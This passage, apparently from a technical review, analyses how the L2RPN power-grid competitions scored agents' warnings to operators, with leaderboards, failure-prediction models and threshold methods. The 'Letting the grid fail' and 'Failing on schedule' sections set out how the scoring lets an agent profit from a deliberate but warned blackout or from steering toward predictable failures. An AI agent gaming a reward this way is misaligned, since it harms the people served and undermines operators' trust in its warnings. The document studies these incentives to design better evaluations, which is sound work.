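where q is again the chance of an attack on that line at that step. In the invented example, q is 1 in 5,760. A cost of about 0.0009 points per step, or 1.75 points for an alert that lasts all week, would raise the threshold from 14% to 50%, and the agent would drop all six alerts.

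But the formula now includes the attack probability again, so the agent has to estimate it. This is hard to avoid, because whether a weak line deserves an operator's attention depends on how likely the grid is to lose it. The 2023 rule avoids the difficulty by not counting the attention that alerts take up.

#### Letting the grid fail

Like the 2021 score, the rule leaves some incentive to fail on purpose. Once the opponent has attacked a line with an alert on it, the agent receives +2 if the grid fails within the hour and −1 if it saves the grid. A blackout also ends the week, and with it the chance of later rewards. Early in the week, this makes saving the grid worthwhile because each later attack can bring another +1. If no more attacks are coming, saving the grid brings a total of 0 (−1, then +1 for completing the week), while letting it fail brings +2, and only the operating score discourages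 the agent from choosing the blackout.

### From rewards to the assistant score

RTE (2023) computes the competition's trust score, which it calls the assistant score, in separate code. For each week, the code takes the last value of a function named _AlertTrustScore, replaces anything below −3 with −3, and multiplies the result by 100. The lowest possible weekly score is therefore −300, compared with −200 in 2021.

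Only the last value of _AlertTrustScore counts, so the score presumably carries the results of earlier attacks through to the end of the week. The training reward, by contrast, is always 1 at the last step of a completed week, whatever happened before.

The official function may also use different values from the four in the training reward, which would change the threshold. If it gave no credit for correct results and only deducted 1 point for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, the threshold would fall to 1/11, or about 9%. The floor of −300 pushes the threshold up, because an agent at the floor loses nothing through another mistake, and a miss that would take an agent far below the floor deducts less than its nominal penalty. The 14% threshold is therefore exact for the training reward but only a guide for the official score.

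### How agents produced their alerts

Entrants published much more about how they ran the grid than about how they chose their alerts. The most fully documented method belongs to an example agent that RTE (2023) supplies with Grid2Op. At every step it goes through the lines that the opponent could attack and does the following:

1. It simulates the loss of each line, together with the action it is about to take, one step ahead.
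2. It counts the lines that would be overloaded and notes the highest load as a share of the thermal limit. If the simulation ends in a blackout, it counts every line as overloaded.
3. It ranks the possible losses by the number of overloads, and uses the highest load to break ties.
4. It sends alerts for the worst 30%, but only where the highest load would reach at least 99% of the limit.

The method is simple and takes little computation, but it tests whether the grid would be near or above its limits five minutes after the loss, while the rule scores whether the agent could keep the grid running for an hour. A capable agent might clear the overload with one switching action, which would make the alert false. The method could also miss a slower failure in which the grid is within its limits at first and demand then rises.

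The 30% limit is meant to prevent too many alerts, so it serves as a crude attention budget. The designer chose it even though the scoring rule provides no incentive for one. If half the lines were dangerous, the limit would force the agent to leave some of them without an alert and risk −10 for each attack on them. The 99% threshold is a level of load, not a probability of failure. A designer could connect the two by running the agent through many attacks, recording how often it failed at each simulated load, and sending alerts above the load at which the agent fails more than 14% of the time.

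#### Simulating the agent's own response

A more faithful method would simulate the loss of each line and let the agent respond for the full 12 steps. The main obstacle is computing time, which can be roughly estimated from a later version of a 2023 entry. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* reports that the best-scoring version of this system took about 17,200 seconds to run through 208 test weeks, or about 0.05 seconds per step. With 20 attackable lines, the full method would add 240 simulated steps to every real one, which would take about 12 seconds at that average speed. But steps after a line loss are harder. If each took 1.76 seconds, which only 1% of the system's decisions exceeded, the total would be about seven minutes.

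A control room could probably run these simulations in time, since different lines can be simulated in parallel and a new decision is due only every five minutes. But in a competition, even at the average speed, the 208 test weeks would take about 48 days on the same equipment instead of just under five hours. Designers therefore have good reason to use shortcuts, such as simulating only one step or training a model to estimate the result.

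#### What the entrants reported

Artelys' agent intervened only when a line was overloaded or about to be. A learned model first looked for a switching action. If that was not enough, an optimisation program adjusted production. The agent simulated its actions before applying them. Artelys does not explain how the agent used any of this to produce alerts. *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation* (2024), a conference abstract by Lair, Bossavy and colleagues on the same agent, also covers only the control method.

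Artelys attributes its high assistant score to the agent's ability to foresee its own failures. This is plausible, because the runner-up had a slightly better operating score but a much lower assistant score. The report doesn't show whether the advantage came from a better simulation, a learned model or a well-chosen threshold.

The system in *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* had one neural network that learned which actions work best after the loss of a line and another that did the same for overloads. Each network proposed the 20 most promising actions, which the system then simulated. A designer could use the first network to produce alerts by simulating each line loss, trying the 20 actions and sending an alert if none worked. The article doesn't mention whether the system did this.

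The article reports that the assistant score changed with how the system coordinated its three zones. When the zones acted independently, the system completed 135 of the 208 weeks and scored 35. When they acted in order of priority, it completed 150 weeks and scored 45. The article describes no change to the alerts between the two versions, so the higher score may have come largely from running the grid better. Running the grid better would also raise the training reward, because an agent that survives more attacks without an alert earns more points even if it is no better at recognising the attacks it cannot survive.

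## How warning scores relate to operating performance

A trust score is useful only if it measures something the operating score does not. In the final rankings of the 2021 competition, the alarm score did not change the order of the leading agents, but in the 2023 competition the assistant score determined the winner.

### The 2021 ranking

The organisers calculated each agent's total in 2021 as

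total = 0.7 × operating score + 0.3 × alarm score

and Marot and colleagues reproduce the final leaderboard.

| Rank | Agent | Operating score | Alarm score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xd_silly | 59.80 | 51.94 | 57.45 |
| 2 | SupremaciaChina | 54.69 | 31.17 | 47.63 |
| 3 | maze-rl | 54.18 | 29.61 | 46.81 |
| 4 | IndigoSix | 45.57 | 6.17 | 33.75 |
| 5 | lujixiang | 42.21 | −5.50 | 27.90 |

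The five agents rank in the same order on operating and alarm scores, so any other pair of weights would have produced the same ranking. The correlation between the two scores is above 0.99, and each extra operating point goes with about three extra alarm points. Five agents are a small sample, but two unrelated rankings of five would match exactly only once in 120 times.

The scoring rule itself explains much of this match, because survival earns alarm points even without alarms. An agent that never raises one gets 100 points for each week it survives and −200 for each blackout, so if it survives a share s of the weeks,

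alarm score = 100s − 200(1 − s) = 300s − 200

The winner and the runner-up each survived 16 of 24 weeks. An agent that survived that long without sending any alarms would have an alarm score of zero, so their alarms earned them 52 and 31 points respectively. But a silent agent that survived 21 weeks would have had an alarm score of 62.5, higher than either of theirs.

Giving perfect warning of a blackout that previously had none adds 12.5 points to the average alarm score over 24 weeks. Preventing the blackout adds the same 12.5 points and also raises the operating score, so a team had little reason to work on alarms first.

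The alarm score also affected the totals more than its 30% weight suggests. Marot gives the alarm score's range as −200 to 100, against −100 to 100 for the operating score, and the agents' alarm scores varied much more than their operating scores. Alarm scores widened the gaps between the agents without changing their order, and accounted for 6.2 of the 9.8 points between the winner and the runner-up.

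### Warning quality in the failed weeks

Averaging the alarm points over failed weeks only removes the credit for survival. The points that Marot and colleagues publish for each failed week average about −34 for the winner and about −77 for the runner-up. Those points do not quite reproduce the leaderboard, and working backwards from the leaderboard gives −44 and −106. In both calculations, the winner leads and both agents lost more points through unwarned blackouts than they earned from valid alarms.

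However, the winner's lead mostly disappears in the seven weeks when both agents failed. Each sent a valid alarm in four of those weeks, and their average scores were −53 and −59. Almost all of the remaining difference comes from two other weeks, one in March when the runner-up lost the grid without a valid alarm and one in June when the winner lost it with a perfect alarm.

The June week also shows a flaw in scoring only failed weeks. If the winner had kept the grid running that week, as the runner-up did, it would have been a better agent, but its average over failed weeks would have fallen from −34 to −53. Weeks an agent survives don't count toward this average, while extra failures that are easy to predict raise it. The best agents also have the fewest failures to score, probably in the hardest situations. In any case, eight failures per agent are too few for a firm ranking.

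### The 2023 ranking

The 2023 total included a third part, which rewarded agents for wasting little renewable energy. RTE set the weights at 0.6 for the operating score, 0.25 for the assistant score and 0.15 for renewables. Artelys lists the three best entrants. The last column of the table below leaves out the assistant score and scales the other two weights up to 0.8 and 0.2.

| Entrant | Operating | Renewables | Assistant | Total | Total without assistant score |
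|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 66.2 |
| Second | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.2 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.6 |

Artelys won by less than one point with the assistant score weighted at 25%. Without that score, the second entrant would have won by about three points. Artelys would have come second at any weight below about 19%, with the other two scores kept in the same proportion to each other. RTE's scoring code includes no justification for choosing 25%.

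The two leading agents were only 0.4 points apart on operation but 12 points apart on the assistant score, so the assistant score clearly added information. Some of that information may not have concerned warnings. The operating score covers the cost of energy losses and production changes as well as blackouts, so an agent could survive more weeks at a higher cost, end up with the same operating score and still collect extra assistant points for the attacks it survived. The number of weeks each finalist survived would help settle this, but Artelys doesn't list it.

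Later runs with the 2023 data point both ways. Besides the two versions of its system with separate zones, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* covers a version with one agent for the whole grid, again on 208 weeks:

| Version | Weeks completed | Operating | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones act independently | 135 | 58.93 | 35.07 |
| One agent for the whole grid | 149 | 61.29 | 42.94 |
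| Zones act in order of priority | 150 | 61.50 | 44.61 |

Within this system, the assistant score rises by roughly 0.6 points for each extra week completed. The best version has almost the same operating score as Artelys's agent, but its assistant score is more than 16 points lower. At 0.6 points a week, it would need to complete about 26 more weeks to close that gap, which would almost certainly raise its operating score too. The comparison is rough because the two sets of test weeks may differ, but it suggests that Artelys's agent had a higher assistant score at least partly because it was better at recognising which attacks it could not survive.

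### Testing the alarm rule and the agent separately

A small experiment by Marot and colleagues separates warning from control more clearly than either leaderboard. They ran every combination of two simple alarm rules and two agents on the same 24 scenarios, each a month long. One agent never acted, while the other, an expert agent, simulated many possible actions before choosing one. Neither agent completed any scenario, so every run ended in a failure that the alarm rule could have caught, and neither agent could earn credit by surviving.

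The overload rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and the grid had an overload. The extended rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack. If the simulation predicted a load above a set threshold, the rule sent an alarm for that region, unless it had sent one recently.

| Successful alarms in 24 scenarios | Agent that does nothing | Expert agent |
|---|---|---|
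| **Overload rule** | 14 | 10 |
| **Extended rule** | 21 | 13 |

Both rules worked better for the agent that did nothing. The difference of four scenarios with the overload rule could easily be due to chance, but the difference of eight with the extended rule is less likely to be. Marot and colleagues designed the extended rule after studying failures that the overload rule had missed, and they tested it on the same scenarios, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

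When an agent does nothing, a missing line and an overload together make failure almost inevitable, so an overload is a reliable sign of a coming blackout. An expert agent clears many overloads, but the rule still raises an alarm for each one. If the agent clears nine out of ten, the rule sends nine false alarms for every real one, and when overloads come close together, the attention budget may be used up before the real one arrives. Marot and colleagues found this among the missed failures. In other cases, the grid collapsed so soon after an attack that an alarm triggered by the overload came too late.

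The expert agent's failures are probably also of a different kind. It can often fix problems that develop slowly and have a known remedy, which leaves sudden collapses and unusual combinations of events that are harder to predict with a simple rule. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) provides some further support for this. It sorts the failures of three agents into five groups with distinct causes and finds that some groups are partly specific to certain agents. An alarm rule that suits one agent may therefore work poorly for another.

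Better control can make an agent's warnings worse, and a score that mixes the two can hide the decline. If an agent learns to survive more weeks but fails to warn of a larger share of its remaining failures, its alarm score may still go up.

The experiment is also evidence against judging agents by their warnings alone. The agent with the best alarm record in the table, 21 successful alarms out of 24, never acts on the grid.

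### Failing on schedule

An agent that warns perfectly before a blackout earns as many alarm points as one that gets through the week without a blackout, so only the operating score discourages an agent from failing on purpose. An evaluator can use the weights in the total score to calculate when failing would still raise it.

Suppose an agent that continues to run the grid has a probability q of a blackout without a valid alarm, and otherwise survives the week. Its expected alarm score is 100 − 300q. A deliberate and perfectly warned blackout is certain to score 100. The gain is 300q alarm points, or 90q points in the total. The deliberate blackout also costs it some number L of operating points, which take 0.7L off the total. Failing on purpose therefore pays when

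q > 0.7L / 90

If the blackout loses the agent 10 operating points, the agent gains by failing on purpose once q exceeds about 8%. If it loses the agent 100 points, q has to exceed 78%. A blackout early in the week loses far more points than a late one, so the incentive to fail on purpose is greatest near the end of the week.

To rule out deliberate failure, Marot and colleagues relied on inspecting the weeks in which the grid failed. Inspection would probably catch an agent that switched off a healthy grid, but it could miss one that did less to save a grid already in trouble. A stronger test would be to train the same agent with and without the alarm score in its reward and compare how often the grid fails.

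The problem predates the competitions. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied people who are rewarded for predicting an outcome they can also influence. They designed scoring rules under which a predictor cannot gain by causing the bad outcome.

The 2021 alarm score could move in that direction by paying less for a warned blackout. Let W be the points for a perfectly warned one, with survival still worth 100 and an unwarned blackout −200. On the alarm score alone, failing on purpose then pays when

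q > (100 − W) / 300

| Points for a perfectly warned blackout (W) | Failing on purpose pays if q is above | Points gained by warning of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (2021 rule) | 0% | 300 |
| 50 | 17% | 250 |
| 0 | 33% | 200 |
| −100 | 67% | 100 |
| −200 | never | 0 |

A lower W makes deliberate failure less attractive, but it also gives the agent less reason to warn. No value of W rewards warnings and completely removes the incentive to fail deliberately, so the operating score has to offset the incentive that remains.

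An agent could also cheat by choosing a less safe grid layout in which it can more easily predict when it will fail. This would be subtler, because no single blackout would look deliberate. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that an adviser scored on the accuracy of its predictions has a similar incentive to steer the decision-maker towards predictable choices. Hudson proposes scoring several advisers against each other, so that one gains only what another loses.

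A simpler precaution for a grid would be to finish training the controller before adding a warning module that cannot influence its actions. The two best agents of 2021 came close to this, but only because their teams happened to build them that way.

### One total or two measures

Researchers who work on image classifiers disagree about the same choice. A classifier gives each image a label and a confidence level, and a person can check the images with low confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) favours a single measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the images by confidence, keeps only those above a cut-off, and records the error rate among them. The measure is the average of this error rate over every possible cut-off, so lower is better. It reflects how often errors go undetected, without requiring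 anyone to choose a weight such as 0.3.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) objects that such a measure mixes classifier accuracy with the quality of the confidence estimates. An invented example with ten images illustrates the objection. Classifier A makes one error, and it is more confident about that image than about five of the nine it labels correctly. Classifier B makes four errors, and they are the four images it is least confident about. B's confidence scores separate its errors from its correct labels perfectly, while A's do slightly worse than chance. A still gets the better result (0.085 against 0.113, where lower is better) because it makes fewer errors.

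*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) makes a different criticism of the risk-coverage measure, which is that it gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. The paper's corrected version still combines accuracy with confidence and also ranks A ahead of B.

Whether agent A should rank higher depends on what the score is used for. A grid company choosing an agent wants few unwarned blackouts and cares little whether good control or good warnings achieve this, so a combined measure is reasonable. A designer trying to improve an alarm module needs a measure that does not rise when only the agent's control improves.

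A score that counts only failures has the weakness that the June week revealed. Scorers could instead compare agents at the same alarm rate, or compare their false-alarm rates at the same hit rate, as the medical imaging study does at 80%. An agent would then not look better merely because it sends more alarms. But scorers can adjust an agent's alarm rate only if the agent reports how confident it is, and warnings in both competitions were simply on or off. For on-off warnings, the best method is probably to keep the agent the same and change only the alarm rule, as in Marot and colleagues' experiment.

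The organisers' account of trust also fits two separate measures better than a single total. Marot and colleagues plot operating performance on one axis and the rate of predicted failures on the other, and Marot describes warnings as a way to build trust once performance is "good enough". Taken literally, this means setting a minimum operating score and comparing warnings only among the agents that meet it. A weighted total would instead let alarm points make up for poor control.

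In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored how well an agent's confidence indicates its success, which they call predictability, separately from accuracy. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

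Even their predictability score does not fully escape the problem, though. It is

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the agent's stated confidence in a task and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that succeeds at 95% of tasks and always states 95% scores about 0.95, although it has no idea which tasks it will fail. An agent that succeeds at half and always states 50% scores 0.75. The better agent gains 0.2 without any better foresight, much as a silent L2RPN agent gains alarm points by surviving. Rabanser and colleagues also report how often an agent is more confident about a task it completes than about one it fails. That figure would expose both of these agents, and it is the more useful one for judging warnings.

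### Benchmarks since 2023

The main grid benchmarks that have followed the competitions do not score warnings. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by survival rate, the share of a simulated month for which the grid keeps running. Its training reward combines survival, line loads and cost. Two of the L2RPN organisers, Donnot and Marot, co-wrote it, but it leaves human supervision to future work.

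The benchmark's results show why warnings would still matter. A standard learning method aided by hand-written rules reached a survival rate of 0.99 on a 14-substation grid, but none of the standard methods in the main results exceeded 0.28 on the 118-substation grid with line attacks. An operator supervising one of these agents on the larger grid would have to take over often, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent would call for help in time.

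In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divide the grid among several agents and report survival, reward and violations of safety limits. They call for evaluation to go beyond average survival and suggest looking at economic effects and rare but critical failures, but they do not include warnings to an operator in these suggestions.

Another benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), penalises agents for claims they have not validated, which makes it closer to a trust score. But it covers engineering studies of a grid, such as checking which line outages the grid could withstand, rather than live control, so it does not test whether an agent warns of an approaching blackout.

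RL2Grid and MARL2GRID-TR both run on Grid2Op, which already contains the alarm and alert functions from the competitions, so adding a warning score would take fairly little new software. Until someone adds one, researchers can use these benchmarks to show that agents survive longer, but not that they have become better at recognising when they are about to fail.

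## Predicting an agent's failure from recorded runs

The agents in the L2RPN competitions had to produce their own warnings. Researchers can instead leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to recognise when it is about to fail. They run the agent through many simulated weeks, recording the state of the grid at each step and whether the run ends in a blackout. They then label each recorded state, for example "blackout in 15 minutes" or "no blackout soon", and train the model to predict the label from the state. The trained model can then monitor a new run and warn the operator.

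A separate model that predicts failures gives the agent no reason to fail on purpose, which is true of any warning module added after the agent is trained. It also works for agents that don't output confidence estimates for their actions. Its main drawback is that it needs thousands of failures to learn from, and only a simulator can supply that many.

### Types of failure

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*. They recorded three agents on a simulated grid with 118 substations:

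- The do-nothing agent never acts.
- The Senior agent changes the layout of single substations once a line reaches 95% of its limit. It also reconnects lines and periodically returns the grid to its original layout.
- The topology agent extends the Senior agent. When the highest line load is between 85% and 95%, it looks for a better layout for the grid as a whole.

Each agent went through 1,662 simulated weeks ten times, with different random events each time, which makes 16,620 runs per agent. The do-nothing agent failed in 99% of its runs, the Senior agent in 70% and the topology agent in 69%. Together they produced 39,635 failures.

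Lehna and colleagues described each failure by 13 variables, such as the number of disconnected lines and the highest line load five minutes before the blackout. They condensed these into six combined variables and grouped the failures with k-means clustering, which assigns each failure to the group whose average it most resembles. Five groups fitted the data best.

| Group of failures | Do-nothing agent | Senior agent | Topology agent |
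|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology (layout) | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Decreased consumption | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Increased flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Increased generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Number of failures** | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |

The two agents that switch substations each have about 1,400 failures with disconnected lines, compared with 9,225 for the do-nothing agent. But they each have about 7,000 failures in the changed-topology group, compared with 1,573 for the do-nothing agent. Five minutes before the blackout, the most heavily loaded line is on average 3% above its limit in the changed-topology group and 43% above in the disconnected-lines group. An operator who watched only line loads would therefore see a much weaker sign of the switching agents' typical failure than of the do-nothing agent's.

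The groups describe the grid's state just before a blackout, which may differ from the cause. An agent may change many substations because the grid is already in trouble, and an agent that survives longer has more time to change them. Runs in the changed-topology group did last longest, with a median of 496 steps, or 1.7 days. The group names are also imprecise. A tenth of the failures of the do-nothing agent, which never switches a substation, fall in the changed-topology group.

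The increased-generation group may partly reflect how the researchers measured change. They compared production before the blackout with production at the start of the week. Every week starts at night, when some generators produce very little, so average production in this group appears to rise more than a hundredfold. Runs in this group failed fastest, after a median of half a day.

### Predicting a blackout up to 25 minutes ahead

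To train their predictors, Lehna and colleagues took states from one, three and five steps (5, 15 and 25 minutes) before each blackout. They added an equal number of "survival" states from at least 30 minutes before any blackout. The models had to assign each state to one of these four classes. The researchers split the 189,563 states by scenario, so that no model was trained on a test scenario.

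They compared five models. The best was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Model | Correct class out of four | Balanced accuracy | Survival or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 82% | 76% | 87% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 73% | 83% |
| CEM (neural network) | 79% | 73% | 84% |
| GANDALF (neural network) | 79% | 72% | 84% |
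| Random forest | 73% | 62% | 82% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers across the four classes, so the survival states count for a quarter of it instead of half. The last column measures only whether the model could tell a survival state from a failure state, whatever the lead time.

RTE also gave the researchers access to the validation scenarios from its 2022 competition, which supplied another 6,036 states. LightGBM was again 87% accurate, and no model's result changed by more than a percentage point. Lehna and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution test and conclude that the model generalises well to new scenarios. The result is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised its training weeks, but because the new scenarios came from the same competition, it is little evidence of how the model would perform on a different grid or under a different pattern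 of attacks.

#### What the model relied on

Each state contains 4,295 variables. Of the 30 that helped LightGBM most, 16 count how long a particular line has been overloaded. These counters are sensible predictors, but they stay at zero until an overload begins, so their warnings tend to come late.

The top 30 also include the hour of the day and the number of steps since the scenario began. The hour could be useful in a control room because demand follows a daily pattern. The number of steps has no obvious equivalent on a real grid, which doesn't restart every week, so a model that relies on it may lose some accuracy outside the simulator.

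The simulated grid has a flaw at an important line between substations 21 and 22. If the opponent attacks this line, the remaining lines in the area overload and the grid collapses in less than three steps, whatever the agent does. These collapses account for 4,057 of the failures, or about one in ten. Twenty-five minutes before such a blackout, the attack has not yet happened and the grid may look healthy. A model that has to predict the blackout itself therefore has little evidence to use, whereas a 2023-style alert on that line would always be correct.

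### What 87% accuracy means for an operator

Suppose the model is right at 87% of steps, both when a blackout is coming and when it is not. In a week with no blackout, it would give a false warning at 13% of the 2,016 steps, which is about 260 false warnings, or 37 a day.

The published results allow a closer estimate. Let s be the share of survival states that the model classifies correctly and f the average share for the three failure classes. Survival states make up half the data, so

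accuracy = (s + f) / 2 = 0.82

balanced accuracy = (s + 3f) / 4 = 0.76

which gives s = 0.94 and f = 0.70. To reach 87% on survival versus failure, the model must also recognise about 80% of the failure states as failures of some kind. Its hit rate is therefore about 80% and its false-alarm rate about 6%, or between 3% and 9% once rounding is taken into account. At 6%, a quiet week would bring about 120 false warnings instead of 260.

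The true figure is probably lower still. The researchers picked survival states with heavily loaded lines, which are the easiest to mistake for failures, but most steps in a quiet week don't have such heavily loaded lines. False warnings would also tend to come one after another, because a grid changes little in five minutes, and an operator would probably treat consecutive warnings as one. A designer could also make the model warn only at a higher probability of failure, but it would then miss more failures.

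Even so, most warnings could be false in a week that does end in a blackout. The failed runs lasted 540 steps on average. At the estimated rates, the model would warn at four of the last five steps and at about 32 of the 535 before them, so only one warning in nine would be correct. This problem does not show up in the test results because half of the test states come from just before a blackout, a far larger share than in normal operation.

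#### The time left to act

The model is most reliable shortly before a blackout, when its warning is least useful. For states five minutes before a blackout, it gave the correct class an average probability of 81%. But the ideal warning comes 35 minutes ahead, and the 2021 competition would have counted a five-minute warning as a miss.

For states 25 minutes before a blackout, the model predicted an average survival probability of 38%. Lehna and colleagues explain that these states are hard to tell apart from safe ones because a sudden event, such as an attack, can destabilise the grid very quickly. They still argue that a 25-minute warning would alert the operator in time. Such a warning would score 84 out of 100 on the 2021 timing curve, but would come ten minutes later than the ideal.

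The data labels make earlier warnings even less likely. A state 35 minutes before a blackout can count as a survival state because it lies outside the 30-minute limit. The model therefore learns not to warn at a time when a warning would have earned full marks in the 2021 competition. Adding classes for 35 and 60 minutes would fix this, though accuracy would presumably fall further.

Accuracy does not measure when a warning comes or how many false alarms occur in a week. Robotics researchers have begun to measure both. *ReAP* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether a robot's next actions will lead to failure, and evaluates it with a single measure that combines detection, timeliness and false alarms. The monitor scored highest on this measure in all four simulated settings. A grid predictor could be compared with the competition agents in the same way, by running it live through whole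 weeks.

### Failure prediction since 2024

Most of the later work on warnings from grid agents comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its progress report for the year to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world Network operation*, is in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The report lists graph neural networks for "improved failure prediction" among the project's advances, along with evidential networks and conformal prediction for estimating uncertainty.

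The report gives no figures for any of the three methods. In May 2026, the project's publication list on CORDIS included the 2024 study but no paper specifically on these methods. The 82% and 87% from the 2024 study therefore remain the project's main published results on failure prediction.

#### Graph neural networks

LightGBM receives the state of the grid as a list of numbers, with no information about which line connects to which substation. A graph neural network has these connections built in and repeatedly updates its description of each substation using the descriptions of neighbouring substations, so it can learn a pattern in one part of the grid and recognise it elsewhere. Lehna and colleagues suggested such networks as the next step.

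Graph neural networks may predict failures more reliably than ordinary neural networks when the grid layout changes. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) found that they generalised better to unfamiliar grid layouts. But the task there was choosing switching actions, so the advantage may not carry over to predicting failures.

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) comes closer to a warning system. Its graph model predicts what will happen over the next five steps after each possible action, including doing nothing, changing production or reconnecting a line. A controller takes the action with the lowest predicted risk of a final collapse. This greatly reduced collapses compared with doing nothing, but that is a weak baseline because the do-nothing agent in the 2024 study failed almost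 every time.

The method uses its predictions to choose actions, but a designer could easily make the controller also call the operator when even the best action carries a high risk. The 2021 winner raised an alarm when its search found no remedy. A model that predicts risk could raise one before the situation became hopeless.

#### The alarm functions in AINETUS

The project is releasing its software under the name AINETUS. Bessa, the project's coordinator, lists three alarm functions in the February 2026 presentation *AINETUS*: failure prediction, uncertainty modelling and a dashboard that explains the agent's behaviour. Bessa planned to integrate the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026. On its *AINETUS* page, LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software, classes the project as a "sandbox", an early stage, and lists smart alarm management as a future use.

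Hassouna's *failure_prediction* provides code for the same five models as the 2024 study, none of which is a graph neural network, and refers to the same data. Anyone can therefore repeat or extend the 2024 tests, but this part of AINETUS doesn't yet go beyond them.

AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure* is a newer program, and it asks a conditional question much like that of the 2023 alerts. Given a forecast of the grid one hour ahead, would the agent fail if a certain line disconnected? It runs on the 36-substation grid from the 2021 competition and works as follows:

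1. One model forecasts consumption and production an hour ahead. A second model estimates how large the forecast's errors are likely to be.
2. A neural network estimates how familiar the current state is to the agent.
3. A simulator calculates the state of the grid under the forecast, disconnects a critical line and records whether the grid fails within the following hour.
4. A classifier learns from many such cases to predict failure from the state of the grid, the two uncertainty estimates and the identity of the line.

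The network in the second step is an evidential network, trained to copy the agent's choices. An ordinary network would give each action a probability. An evidential network gives each action i a number αᵢ, which in the usual design is 1 plus the amount of evidence for that action. With K actions, the uncertainty is

u = K / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

If there are 100 possible actions and no evidence for any of them, the sum is 100 and u is 1. If training has provided 300 units of evidence, the sum is 400 and u falls to 0.25. Because u depends only on the total evidence, evidence divided between two good actions lowers the uncertainty as much as the same amount for one.

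A high u is a reason for caution, but the agent may still succeed, since an unfamiliar state may be easy to handle. An agent can also fail in a familiar state. The attack on the line between substations 21 and 22 occurred thousands of times in the 2024 data, so an agent trained on such runs could be familiar with it and still have no remedy. Also, u describes the copy's uncertainty, which may differ from the agent's. AINETUS sensibly uses u as one input to the classifier instead of warning on u alone.

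*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, a 2026 study of local power networks, uses data held back from training to set a limit on the agent's uncertainty. When the uncertainty exceeds that limit, a backup controller takes over. The limit determines how often this happens, so if a human operator replaced the backup controller, the limit would also need to account for the operator's workload.

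#### Rules that an operator can read

AINETUS also turns its predictions into short rules. One language model writes a rule for each line, a second criticises it for false alarms and missed failures, and the program translates the result into English. One sample rule predicts that the agent will fail after the loss of a certain line if the highest line load is at least 74% and the uncertainty u is at least 0.79.

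The live test simulates the loss of the line and shows a warning only if the grid fails in the simulation. This removes many false alarms but cannot catch a failure that the rule missed. In the sample output, the agent fails at step 259 after warnings at steps 247 and 251, which are 60 and 40 minutes ahead. Both would give an operator the full 35 minutes. But this is a single illustrative run, and AINETUS gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

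The English translation also needs checking, because a readable explanation helps only if it matches the rule that triggers the warning. In one documented example, the rule requires an uncertainty of at least 0.79, but the English sentence gives "<= 0.79". An operator who relied on that sentence would expect the agent to fail in familiar situations, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

### Choosing an error rate with conformal prediction

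A model's output is not yet a warning. Someone has to decide whether a failure score of 0.3 or 0.7 should alert the operator, and the scores may not be reliable probabilities. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded cases, so that the designer can choose an error rate in advance. To miss no more than 10% of blackouts at a lead time of 25 minutes, for example, a designer could:

1. collect 99 states from 25 minutes before a blackout, each from a different run that played no part in training the model;
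2. record the model's failure score for each state;
3. sort the scores and take the tenth lowest as the threshold;
4. warn the operator whenever a new score reaches the threshold.

If a new failure comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. The model misses the failure only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10%. With n recorded failures and a chosen miss rate a, the threshold is the kth lowest of their scores, where k is a(n + 1) rounded down.

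This works even for a poor model, but a poor model produces more false alarms. If it gives many failures the same low scores as safe states, a threshold low enough to catch those failures will also flag safe states. LightGBM's difficulty with states 25 minutes before a blackout suggests that limiting misses to 10% at that lead time would produce many false alarms.

A designer can instead set the false-alarm rate by applying the same steps to safe states and warning only when a score is above a high threshold. To allow an average of one false warning in a week of 2,016 steps, the designer needs at least 2,015 safe states and, with that minimum, would warn only when a new score exceeded all of theirs. The miss rate would then depend on the model, because conformal prediction lets the designer set only one of the two error rates. Lowering both would require a better model.

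The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over all failures. Only 1% of the failures in the 2024 data belong to the increased-generation group, so a model could miss all of them and still meet an overall target of 10%. A designer who knows the groups can calculate a threshold for each and use the lowest. This helps catch the rare kinds of failure but causes more false alarms.

#### When the grid changes

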